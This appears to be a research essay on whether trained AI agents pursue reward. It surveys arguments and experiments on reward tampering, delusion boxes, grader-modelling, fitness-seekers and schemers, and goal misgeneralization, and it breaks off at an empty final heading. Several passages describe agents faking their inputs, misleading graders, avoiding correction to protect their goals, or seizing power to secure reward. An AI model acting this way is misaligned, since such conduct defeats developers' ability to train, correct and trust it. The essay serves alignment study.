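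Gray accepted starvation as a real reason, but one that depends much more on circumstances. Someone could design a training schedule that keeps producing situations where old habits fail, and developers who want agents that master new games on the first attempt will probably design one. Turner conceded that if a network already contained some reward-driven machinery, he would expect training to strengthen it into a substantial influence, though he was very uncertain. His position therefore depends heavily on what the network contains when reinforcement learning begins.

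### From no input to no goal

Dai's story starts with a number that the agent can see, so its first steps never happen if the reward is withheld. Withholding the reward therefore helps when the agent would have had no other way to learn about it. The claim that a policy *cannot* pursue an unseen reward is much stronger, and it depends on how one interprets "direct access".

People often pursue things they will never observe. One of Mikulik's own examples of what people want is a legacy, and a person who wants to be remembered after death will not be there to see it. That person needs a concept of being remembered and some idea of which actions make it likelier. The maze agent has no direct access to doors either, and works out where a door is from an image or some other list of numbers. In both cases, evidence and a concept link the agent to its goal. A coding agent that has read the task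 description and run the visible tests also has evidence about its reward, though less than it has about the files in front of it.

After making the claim about access, Mikulik adds that developers can at best hope that whatever objective the policy does have access to accurately represents the reward. But a policy that pursued an accurate representation of its reward would be a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, which concerns only what an agent chooses. The access argument therefore rules out the number stored by the training code as the policy's goal, but it doesn't rule out the policy's own idea of that number.

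The question is then whether the policy has a concept of reward and whether training attaches a goal to it. If an agent starts with random parameters and has seen only mazes, it is hard to see where it would get a concept of training code or graders. Withholding the reward removes the most likely source. A language model learns about all of these things from its pretraining text, and withholding the reward during reinforcement learning can't remove what it has learned.

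Turner compares thoughts about reward with thoughts about the colour of the walls. If an agent puts trash away in a blue room, nobody expects it to reason "if putting this away will make the wall blue, do it" and so develop a goal about blue walls, and he asks why reward should be different. This is a fair challenge for a cleaning robot that has learned everything from its own experience. It is much weaker for a language model, because its training text constantly connects doing tasks with getting marks, points and prizes, and hardly ever with the colour of a wall. Turner notes in the essay that putting a pretrained language model into reinforcement learning changes the computations training starts from, in a way he had not yet tried to analyse. He also thinks that updates work more easily along a network's existing abstractions. If so, when a model already has a detailed concept of grading,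 updates can work along it.

An agent can still understand a concept without making it a goal. Many people understand genetic fitness and make no attempt to maximize it. But humans acquired their desires long before anyone thought of that concept, whereas a language model learns the concept of reward in pretraining, before the developer begins selecting for reward. Evolution is therefore a poor guide to how withholding reward will affect language models, though it illustrates Mikulik's general distinction well.

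The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the comparison with evolution for other reasons. He thought that humans have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that it would become stronger under further selection. He also doubted that human brains are purely products of reinforcement learning, so the fact that people don't simply chase reward is weak evidence about agents that are.

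### When it pays to think about the grader

In his comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform just trying to complete the task. Training moves policies towards higher reward, so he expects it to favour the first approach over time. This is his main objection, and it doesn't depend on whether the policy can see its reward.

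The reward and the task are rarely the same thing. Suppose two policies do the same coding work and neither ever sees a score. The first, a task-doer, tries to deliver what the request asks for and earns an average reward of 0.90. The second, a grader-modeller, predicts what the hidden tests are likely to check and averages 0.95. For example, the request may not specify what a search should return when it finds nothing. The task-doer picks whatever would be most useful, while the grader-modeller picks what test authors usually expect. The grader-modeller needs only the request and a general knowledge of how people test software.

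The training code computes both scores, so the update can favour the grader-modeller even though the policy never sees them. Even a small gap can have a large effect when the update depends on an attempt's score relative to its group, as in the coding run described earlier. If seven attempts score 0.90 and the eighth scores 0.95, the average is 0.906, the standard deviation is 0.0165, and the eighth attempt has an advantage of about 2.6. Its advantage would be the same if it had scored 1 and the other seven had scored 0.

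Real scores also vary by luck, which weakens the effect. If each attempt either passes or fails, with a 90% chance of passing for the task-doer and 95% for the grader-modeller, the difference of 0.05 is only about a sixth of the spread in single scores. On any one task, luck will usually matter more. But the coding run scored about 27,600 attempts, and over that many, an advantage in the same direction throughout the run becomes detectable.

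Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this depends on how often reward and task completion differ. He found it plausible that training would produce a task-doer if the two matched almost perfectly everywhere except in rare cases where the AI could seize control of the reward itself, but less plausible if small deviations were always present. For instance, when people rate a model's answers, the model can do slightly better on almost every task by working out which answer will get the highest rating, and this gives it a small incentive to think about the grader.

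Now suppose the grader is perfect, so the hidden tests check exactly what the request asks for. Both policies then score 0.95 and behave the same way on every training task. Nothing in the training data favours one over the other, and withholding the reward doesn't change that, because neither policy was using it.

Withholding the score can still affect the size of the gap. A grader-modeller that saw its score after every step would soon learn what the tests reward. Without the score it has to guess, and will sometimes guess wrong. It might then average 0.92 instead of 0.95, or fall below 0.90 if guessing at the tests took time away from the work. Improving the grader also narrows the gap, as when Xiaomi's team removes tests for requirements that the task description never mentions.

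Turner was not persuaded that a higher score determines what training will produce. He argued that a score explains why an outcome would be favoured, but not how a series of small updates would lead a network there. A maze agent's network has to distinguish exits from walls to turn right at the correct moment, so updates will build features for exits and walls. Nothing comparable requires it to represent where in a computer's memory the reward is stored. Christiano offered language models as a counterexample. GPT-3 presumably began with crude statistical associations between words, without thinking about meaning, and ended up representing some of that meaning. Turner replied that the comparison is imperfect because pretraining shows the network the correct next word every time, whereas reinforcement learning gives it information only about the actions it tried.

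Steve Byrnes, who models the human brain as a reinforcement learning system, took a position between the two. In the first few tasks, reward and task completion usually go together, so an agent might come to want either or both. Even if a reward-focused policy earned slightly more later on, other features of training, such as penalties that keep the network simple, could favour the policy that earned less. Once it was clever enough, an agent that already wanted to complete the task might also avoid experiences that would change what it wanted.

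Turner gives an example of this last possibility. Past updates have made an agent seek raspberries, which earn a reward of 1. A blueberry that earns a reward of 100 lies at the end of a maze. The agent foresees that if it ate the blueberry, the update would make it seek blueberries and it would collect fewer raspberries. So it stays out of the maze, and the update never happens. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, found this combination of abilities bizarre, since an agent that can predict how an update would change it should also be able to predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a system that plans with a learned model, would do so. Daniel Filan's doubt was that training in a complicated environment rewards agents for trying new things in case they turn out well, and that this habit would eventually lead them into the maze.

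Whichever side is right about the blueberry, an agent can protect its goals in this way only if it knows that it is in training and how reward would change it. This defence of task-focused goals therefore has nothing to do with ignorance of reward, and withholding the reward signal does not affect whether the agent has that knowledge.

### Goals that need no reward input

Reward is also not the only thing an agent could pursue that would make it do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a wider family of motives. A cognitive pattern is "fit" to the extent that training and the developer's other choices lead to its shaping how the deployed model behaves. A fitness-seeker pursues that influence directly, or pursues something that closely leads to it, such as reward. Redwood Research distinguishes three main types, presented as idealized cases with blurry boundaries:

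- **A reward-on-the-episode seeker** wants high reward for the current attempt.
- **A return-on-the-action seeker** wants whatever will strengthen the particular action it is taking now.
- **A deployment influence seeker** wants to be the version that developers select and deploy, even if this means giving up reward.

The second type aims at the quantity that the policy gradient commonly uses to weight each action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later rewards counting for less:

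$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return as the whole episode. An agent seeking the return on its current action then behaves just like one seeking the reward for the episode, so training can't favor one over the other.

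The action with the highest expected return is not always the one that training strengthens most, because of details of the algorithm. Many training methods limit how far one update can change an action's probability, typically to about 20% of its current value, so a probability of 20% can rise to 24% at most. Suppose a sure return of 1 is enough to reach that limit, while a gamble returns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and a return of 0 changes nothing. The gamble has five times the expected return, but if both actions start at 20%, the gamble's probability rises by an average of 2 percentage points and the sure return's by 4. An agent that wanted return would gamble, but in this case the algorithm favours an agent that wants to be strengthened and so takes the sure return.

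None of these motives requires reward as an input. An influence seeker needs to know that developers train, test and choose between models, and a language model can learn this by reading. Hiding a score from it would remove some information about how well it was doing, but it could not observe its own selection during an episode even if it saw the score.

Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers plausible for the same reasons as reward-seekers. Both have a single simple goal that applies in every context, and training may strengthen a pattern more if it is useful on more tasks. A schemer, by contrast, performs well in training as a means to some long-term aim of its own. It has to keep reminding itself why it is performing well, and training might weaken that reasoning because it never affects the schemer's behaviour there. Training could also produce a collection of narrower drives that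 together lead to equally fit behaviour, which is close to what Turner expects. All of these could score equally well, so which one emerges would depend on other things, such as how easily the network can learn it. Redwood Research thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all, and the case for them is an argument about incentives, with the same limits as Christiano's.

The types differ in how easily developers could detect them. One proposed detection method is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model complete control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container and watch what it does. A reward-on-the-episode seeker that believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum, even if it knew the developers would then not deploy it. An influence seeker would not misbehave. If developers kept training until no model failed the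 test, they might end up with influence seekers instead, or with reward-seekers that had learned not to believe the offer.

It is less clear what an agent that wants reward would do in deployment, where usually nobody is scoring it. It might act on its other motives, or it might always behave as if it were in training, since an agent that relaxed whenever it wrongly thought it was unobserved would have scored worse. Withholding reward removes one clue that training is over, because an agent used to seeing its reward could notice in deployment that it was gone. So if an agent that never saw its reward did acquire a goal about reward from some other source, it would have more reason to keep acting as though it would be graded.

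## Mathematical models of agents that receive reward as an input

Turner, Christiano and their critics argue about which goals training gives a policy. In an older body of theory, agents maximize reward by definition and receive the reward as an input. Theorists work out what such an agent would do if it understood the world very well.

### AIXI

The best-known of these agents is Hutter's idealized agent, AIXI. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* uses the same arrangement, in which the agent perceives the reward signal and always aims to get as much reward as possible. To get different behaviour, a designer changes when the environment gives reward, without changing the agent.

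AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It considers every computer program that could have produced its percepts so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a 20-bit program counts eight times as much as a 23-bit one. It then chooses the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_t+\dots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

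The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that would respond to the actions with this sequence of observations o and rewards r, so it measures how plausible the sequence is. The brackets contain the total reward from now until the horizon, step m. The alternating sums and maxima average over the percepts that might arrive, with the agent picking the best action at every later step. No real computer could do this calculation, because it covers every possible program.

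Unlike the policy gradient, AIXI's formula chooses actions by their predicted reward. It contains no other term for what the designers wanted, so AIXI is indifferent between earning a reward of 1 as they intended and getting the same reward another way.

### A device that falsifies the agent's inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could alter their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which runs a program written by the agent and can change any percept before it reaches the agent. They compared four agents that plan in the same way but maximize different things, and supported most of their conclusions with informal arguments rather than full proofs.

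| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its percepts | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined on its observations, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself the observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its own inputs | Yes, to produce an easily predictable sequence |
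| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently, because faked inputs teach it nothing about the world behind the box |

The result for the knowledge-seeking agent applies to a version that already knows its true environment, though the two researchers expect a version that has to learn its environment to behave similarly.

The reinforcement-learning agent has to be fairly confident that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it could earn without using the box. Using the box earns at least p per step, and ignoring it earns at most p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is 67% when r̄ is 0.5 and 91% when r̄ is 0.9.

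The goal-seeking agent receives no external reward. Its own function returns 1 when its observations meet the goal, and each extra step halves the value of getting there. Suppose the agent needs ten actions to reach the goal honestly but could use the box to fake it with three observations. Reaching the goal honestly is then worth at most $2^{-10}$, and using the box is worth at least $p \cdot 2^{-3}$, where p is the probability that the box works. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds $2^{-7}$, about 0.8%.

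Withholding reward is therefore not enough if the agent's goal is a pattern in its own observations. A coding agent that wanted to see the words "all tests passed" could print them itself. But a goal-seeking agent loses more by deceiving itself this way than a reinforcement-learning agent does by overwriting its reward, because it has to replace the observations it would use to navigate, while the reinforcement-learning agent changes one number and still sees the rest of the world accurately.

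Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. Once a reinforcement-learning agent has fixed its reward at 1, only a change to the agent itself can lower it. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best possible reinforcement-learning agent acts exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its original code.

### The box, the camera and the sheet of paper

Ring and Orseau assume that their agents have already discovered the delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne explained how an agent might learn that its reward depends on its own inputs. Cohen goes through the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, and The Decoder republished a shorter account he wrote with Hutter.

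Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports, always correctly, how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. After a while the agent has two explanations for its past rewards:

- **The distal hypothesis:** the reward is the number on the box.
- **The proximal hypothesis:** the reward is the number the camera sees.

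The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. Both fit every reward so far, because the two numbers have always been the same. The agent can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the paper shows 0.9, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9 and discards the distal hypothesis. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees.

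Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1% and expects to gain 0.5 per step from controlling the camera if that hypothesis is true. Testing loses the agent at most one step's reward. With a million steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 5,000. With five steps left, it is 0.025, which is too little to justify the test. Cohen therefore regards agents that care only about the next few rewards as one way to avoid the problem.

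The argument also requires the agent to form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would, to plan rationally under uncertainty, and to start without an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis. Cohen thinks a chess program would fail the last condition, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is much simpler than any hypothesis that includes a computer on Earth running the game. The bias is less likely in an agent whose work already requires it to understand computers and cameras.

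Cohen and Hutter also conclude that if the agent can gain enough power, it will use all the energy it can get to protect its camera, because there is always some risk left to reduce. This conclusion depends on two further assumptions, that some way of taking over exists and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat the people trying to stop it.

An agent that never sees its reward can't learn the result of the experiment, because the result is the reward. It can hold up the paper, but it can't observe whether it earned 0.4 or 0.9, so its beliefs stay the same unless it learns the reward through a memory file or one of the other leaks.

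The training code, however, does receive the 0.9, and its update makes holding up paper more likely. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator where such accidents can happen. The learning algorithm reads the reward as the distance between two blocks. Suppose the base block is at position 2 and the other at 2.5, giving a reward of 0.5. If the agent knocks the base block to position 1, the reward becomes 1.5. The simulator places the second block relative to where the base block originally stood, so every later reward is also 1 too high. Even if the designers hid the reward from the policy, a policy-gradient update could still make the agent more likely to bump into the block.

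Cohen also uses "reward" to mean any observation that the agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal, not only the number computed by the training code. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to learn what counts as success from something it sees, such as the score, and it could interfere with that signal. By this definition, a coding agent that uses visible test results to work out its goal receives reward, and Cohen's argument applies to those results. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that already has a settled goal and runs the tests only to check its work.

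### When an agent has a reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues analyse these incentives with *causal influence diagrams*, in which squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it maximizes, and circles are everything else. Solid arrows show what influences what. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward diamond. Such a path makes the incentive possible but not certain. When an agent's actions can change the program that computes its reward, a path runs from the action through the later version of the program to the later reward, so a reward-maximizer may have a reason to rewrite the program.

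Hiding the reward removes the dotted arrow from earlier rewards to later decisions but leaves the path through the reward program intact. By the diagram rule, an agent that maximizes reward and already knows how the program works has the same incentive to tamper whether or not it sees the reward. In the simplest of Everitt's diagrams, the agent chooses its actions from the current state alone. Past rewards are useful to an agent that is unsure what earns reward, and withholding them leaves it unsure.

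Withholding the reward signal can even give an agent more reason to tamper. In one of Everitt's examples, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it can see in a goal area, and it can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It sees only four tiles at a time, so four pictures fill its view and earn the maximum reward, but then it can no longer see where it is going. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fool that one and keep its own view clear. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate observations strengthen the incentive to tamper with the reward function's input.

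Coding agents whose grader runs in its own sandbox are in this position. If such an agent wanted reward and found a way to mislead the grader, it would not lose any of its own information by doing so.

### Agents that score outcomes with their own utility function

Other proposals change what the agent maximizes. Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that an agent should choose actions by applying its own utility function to its history of actions and observations, instead of adding up the rewards it receives. He called this observation-utility maximization. Everitt and colleagues count him among several researchers who discussed a way to stop agents tampering with their reward functions, and they express the change as a switch from the first of these sums to the second:

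$$\sum_{k=t+1}^{m} R(S_k;\Theta_k) \qquad\qquad \sum_{k=t+1}^{m} R(S_k;\Theta_t)$$

Here $S_k$ is the state of the world at step k, and $\Theta_k$ is the reward function in force at that step. An agent that maximizes the first sum scores each future state with the reward function in force at that future step. An agent that maximizes the second scores them all with its reward function at the current step, t. Suppose each agent could replace its function with one that always returns 1, and then do nothing for 100 steps. The first agent would value this plan at 100, while the second would value it at 0 if its current function gives no reward for unfinished work.

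Everitt's main example shows where the second kind of agent can still go wrong. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but by mistake the reward function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The agent can walk past the user, who will correct the function, or step on floor tiles that flip either value. The best behaviour depends on the design:

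- **The reward-maximizer** sets both values to +1 and collects everything. With two rocks and one diamond, it earns 3 per step, compared with 2 under the original function and 1 under the corrected one.
- **An agent that uses its current function and foresees how a correction would change its later actions** leaves the tiles alone, but avoids the user and collects rocks.
- **An agent that uses its current function and plans as if no correction will change its later actions** has no reason to avoid the user. It ends up with the corrected function and collects the diamond.

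The agent that avoids the user resembles Turner's raspberry-seeker, which stays out of the maze to protect its taste for raspberries. It never tampers to get more reward, but it is also the agent its designers can't correct.

Dewey's proposal deals with an agent that would change its reward function, but it does less about faked inputs because the utility function still depends on observations, as it does for Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent. Everitt and colleagues show that a function of the full history could in principle reward only the intended behaviour, because the history includes the agent's own actions. But such a function would usually be harder to write than a program that carries out the behaviour directly.

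Bill Hibbard proposed defining utility on the agent's model of the world. An agent that knows it has stuck pictures to its lens also knows that the goal area is empty. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* presents this as the natural way to avoid the problem, but adds that the agent needs an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer will come to harm even if their goals are sensible. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could reach a belief that the function wrongly counts as success.

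Designers could also let the agent see its reward but have it treat the number only as evidence about a true reward that it can't observe. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, proves that in some environments this agent loses almost all the true reward it could have had, as does an agent that maximizes the number itself. Their example is a cleaning robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. The robot isn't seeking a faulty reading, but it can't discover the fault because it learns what the shower is worth only by standing in it. One remedy is to let the agent learn about a situation without being in it, for example from a person's careful evaluation.

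### What the models can show about trained policies

All of these results assume an agent with a particular objective rather than deriving the objective from training. Everitt and colleagues set aside the question of what a trained network might aim at and focus on agents that learn while deployed. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that learn in a separate phase, as language models mostly do, but leave the details to later work. The results therefore apply to a trained policy only if training has made it a reward-maximizer.

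On Turner's view, real training does not approach AIXI as its limit, even if AIXI is the best possible reward-maximizer and training keeps increasing reward. His objection to the textbook theorems, that real agents don't keep trying everything, also applies here. A network could become far more capable while pursuing the same things that its early updates strengthened.

A host of Hear This Idea put Turner's objection to Cohen, who answered that an agent is unlikely to become much better than any person at getting reward without trying to. He also thought the disagreement was partly verbal, since saying that a chess program believes reward comes from winning describes the same program as saying that it just wants to win. He prefers the first description because it makes clear that the outcome depends on an enormous bias towards the distal hypothesis. In Cohen's terms, Turner's trash-collecting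 robot has such a bias. They disagree about whether ordinary training would leave a very capable, general agent with a bias strong enough that it never tests the alternative.

Engineers build reward-maximizing machinery into some systems, so it doesn't have to emerge from training. EfficientZero, the system in Cannell's bet, learns to predict the rewards that would follow an imagined series of actions and searches for a series with a high predicted total. Such planners, which Turner leaves out of his claim, show that keeping reward out of the observations and keeping it out of the agent's objective are separate decisions. A planner can learn to predict reward from the training code's records, as a critic does, without ever receiving reward as an input during an episode. It will still choose its actions by predicted reward, and its search will tend to find plans whose reward the predictor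 overestimates.

Most language models have no built-in planner of this kind, but they may share part of AIXI's structure. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from its policy. The better the agent performs, the more accurate the model must be. A very capable policy must therefore be able to predict the consequences of its actions, as AIXI does. The theorem doesn't establish which consequences the policy will prefer, and it gives no particular reason to expect the policy to model a grader that never affects what the agent observes.

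## Experiments in which the agent can see its reward

Hutter defined AIXI to maximize the reward it receives, but no definition specifies how a trained policy will respond to a reward in its observations, so researchers have to find out by experiment. The simplest experiments train small networks from random parameters, so the networks have no information about rewards or graders except what they learn in training.

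### Small agents that learn from their own rewards

Two teams published almost the same design in November 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both used a recurrent network. Such a network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recalculates at every step from the previous hidden state and the new input:

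$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$$

At step t the network receives the current observation $o_t$, its previous action $a_{t-1}$ and the reward $r_{t-1}$ that followed. It updates its hidden state $h_t$ and uses it to choose the next action. The training code uses the same reward to update θ as usual.

The agent also needs many different tasks from one family. The simplest family is the bandit problem, in which the agent chooses between slot machines whose payout rates it doesn't know. It plays one set of machines and then gets a new set with new rates. Duan's team kept the network's hidden state across all the episodes on one task, cleared it before the next task, and trained the network to maximize its total reward over each task's episodes.

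A short calculation shows why this produces a network that learns from its rewards. Suppose there are two machines, and each payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A policy that can't see its reward wins half the time on average whichever machine it picks, and no update can improve on that. A policy that sees the result of its first pull can stay after a win and switch after a loss. A machine that has just paid out has an expected rate of two-thirds, and an untried machine has an expected rate of one-half, so the second pull wins

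$$0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 58\%$$

of the time. Training therefore favours parameters that store the first result in the hidden state and let it influence the second choice. Over longer series it favours better ways of storing and using results, and in the end the changes in the hidden state amount to a learning procedure. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the parameter updates as the slow learning and the changing hidden state as the fast adaptation, although there is only one network.

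Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden units on 20,000 two-machine problems of 100 pulls each, then froze its parameters and tested it on 300 new problems. It lost less to bad choices than two standard bandit algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, the best possible method for a closely related problem. These figures are averages over the best five of 100 training runs with different settings, so they show what the design can achieve but not how reliably. When the team removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance.

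Duan and colleagues compared their agent with several hand-designed algorithms on bandits and randomly generated decision problems with ten states and five actions. The table gives the average total reward.

| Task | Random choice | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random decision problem, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
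| Random decision problem, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

The agent did best on short series and fell behind on long ones. To find out why, the team trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method directly, and it matched that method. The weak point was therefore the outer training algorithm, not the size of the network.

The design also worked in a small 3D maze that the agent saw only as images. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a red block and lost 0.04 per step. Successful runs took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second, when the block was still in the same place. Occasionally the agent forgot where the block was and searched again.

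### What the inner learner does with a reward

Two of the experiments by Wang and colleagues show more precisely how these agents treat the number they see.

In the first experiment, an agent had five pulls on eleven machines. One of the first ten, the winner, paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid a tenth of the winner's number, so a payment of 0.2 meant that machine 2 was the winner. The agent learned to pull the eleventh machine first, even though it paid 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others. It then pulled the winner four times. This earns 20.55 on average, while searching for the winner by trial and error earns about 11. The agent used its first reward to identify the winner, so a payment of 0.1 was as useful to it as a payment of 1.

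The second experiment came from neuroscience. From a starting point, action 1 leads to room A 75% of the time and to room B otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. In each episode, one room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. When the trained agent took action 2, happened to land in room A, and got a reward, it switched to action 1. A learner that simply repeats rewarded actions would have taken action 2 again, but one that knows the layout would switch, because if A is the good room, action 1 leads to a reward 70% of the time and action 2 only 30%.

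Neuroscientists call the first kind of learner "model-free" and the second "model-based", because the second uses a model of how its actions lead to outcomes. The policy gradient is a model-free method, but it produced an agent whose choices looked model-based. Wang and colleagues warn that this pattern has other possible explanations.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, used this kind of result to argue against Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target. Turner had restricted the claim to model-free methods, but Branwen objects that a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that contains a model-based learner, which may pursue reward.

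His example starts with a network that has no inputs and must choose the left or right machine. The left one pays, and the network learns to choose it. If the machines then swap, the network keeps choosing left, and if training resumes, it unlearns the habit only slowly. A recurrent network that sees its past rewards and has trained on many swaps changes machines after a few losses, even with its parameters frozen.

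The number of losses the network needs before it switches depends on how rare swaps are. Suppose the good machine wins 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, and the odds against a swap start at 1,000 to 1. Each loss is nine times as likely if a swap has happened. After three losses the odds of a swap are 729 to 1,000, still slightly against, and after the fourth a swap is more than six times as likely as not. A network that has learned this calculation will switch after four losses.

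The objection succeeds against any rule that infers a policy's goals from the name of the algorithm that trained it. It is a weaker argument against withholding reward, because the network without inputs behaves just as Turner would expect. The two networks in the example differ in whether the policy can see and remember its rewards. Branwen does mention a possible exception, though without an experiment. A large network that kept training through many swaps might come to use its own parameters as a record of past rewards, so that its choice flipped after a certain number of unrewarded updates.

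It is less clear that the recurrent network *values* reward. An agent uses the reward it sees if that reward affects its choices. It values reward, by Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, if it reliably chooses reward over the thing that reward usually accompanies. A bandit problem doesn't offer that choice. A network whose goal is high reward makes the same pulls as one whose goal is to find the good machine and which uses reward as evidence.

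### The side-channel experiment

Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed a test that would separate some of these cases. He wrote it during research at OpenAI that Christiano supervised. It has a training stage with three conditions and a test stage:

1. One agent receives its previous reward as part of its observations.
2. A second agent, trained on the same task, receives no reward.
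3. A third receives, for every action it could take next, the reward that the action would bring.
4. At test time, the experimenters change the reward that the agent sees, and measure how far it keeps pursuing the original reward and how far it switches to the new one.

The agents should have some form of memory so that they can add up rewards over several steps if training favours this. Hubinger suggested varying the setup by adding noise to the displayed reward, or by displaying some function of it, such as the output of a randomly initialized network. He also asked what would happen if the agent had to work to obtain the information.

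Suppose an agent has learned to walk to red doors, and its display has always shown 1 when it reached one. At test time, the display shows 1 at blue doors. Hubinger explained in a comment what each result would mean:

- **The agent keeps going to red doors.** Training has written the goal into the agent's parameters. He calls this internalization.
- **The agent does badly by both standards.** This also suggests internalization, because the agent has not learned to take its goal from the display.
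- **The agent switches to blue doors.** Its parameters direct it to pursue whatever the display indicates. Hubinger calls this modelling and considers it the interesting case.

Modelling could be a good or bad sign. An agent that takes its goal from something outside itself might be easy to correct, because people could change that thing. But an agent might instead follow the signal only to survive training, while having some other aim of its own. The test would not distinguish these two agents, because both would go to the blue doors.

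The display is easiest to follow in the third condition, where the agent sees the next reward for every action and can pick the largest number. The second condition is a baseline, because an agent that has never seen a reward has no display to follow. Its score measures how well a purely internal goal carries over to the test environment.

The test needs a task that the agent could do without looking at its reward, which rules out the bandit problems. Suppose someone reversed the display of one of the frozen two-machine agents, showing 1 for every loss and 0 for every win. With payout rates of 80% and 30%, its inputs would look exactly as they do in an unaltered problem with rates of 20% and 70%. The agent would therefore settle on the worse machine, whatever it valued. The maze in *RL²* would suit the test better, because the agent can see the red block as well as its reward.

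*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to Hubinger's test. Laskin and colleagues pretrained a network on bandit problems, then fixed its parameters and tested it on problems where the best machines were the opposite of those in pretraining. The network still improved as it saw more of its own rewards, so it was not simply repeating the choices that had been rewarded before. But the true payouts had changed along with the displayed ones, so the network was right to follow the display. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the network would have done if the display had been wrong.

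This gap matters for Wei Dai's story about an agent that comes to want the number in its input stream. In the experiments so far, the number was always accurate, so an agent that trusted it and an agent that wanted it would have earned the same reward, and training could not have favoured either.

### An agent that never saw its reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives the best-known example of what an agent may learn when it cannot see its reward. The agent was trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which it runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward for collecting a coin. It saw images of the game but not its reward. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level.

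The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agents still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level and often passed the coin on the way. They had learned to pursue something that had always coincided with the reward.

This experiment is a real version of Mikulik's red-door maze, and it supports his claim that a policy's goal can differ from what training rewarded. It also shows a drawback of withholding reward, because the agents did not learn the goal their designers intended, and neither coins nor reward became their goal.

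The experiment has no comparison group that could see its reward, so it doesn't show that withholding the reward caused the result. Showing the reward would probably have done little within a single level, because the reward arrives only when the agent collects the coin, which ends the level. It could have helped an agent whose memory lasted across levels, like the one in *RL²*. Such an agent might reach the end of a level, see that it had earned nothing, and try something else in the next one, provided that training had included levels where this was worth doing.

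### Language models that see their scores

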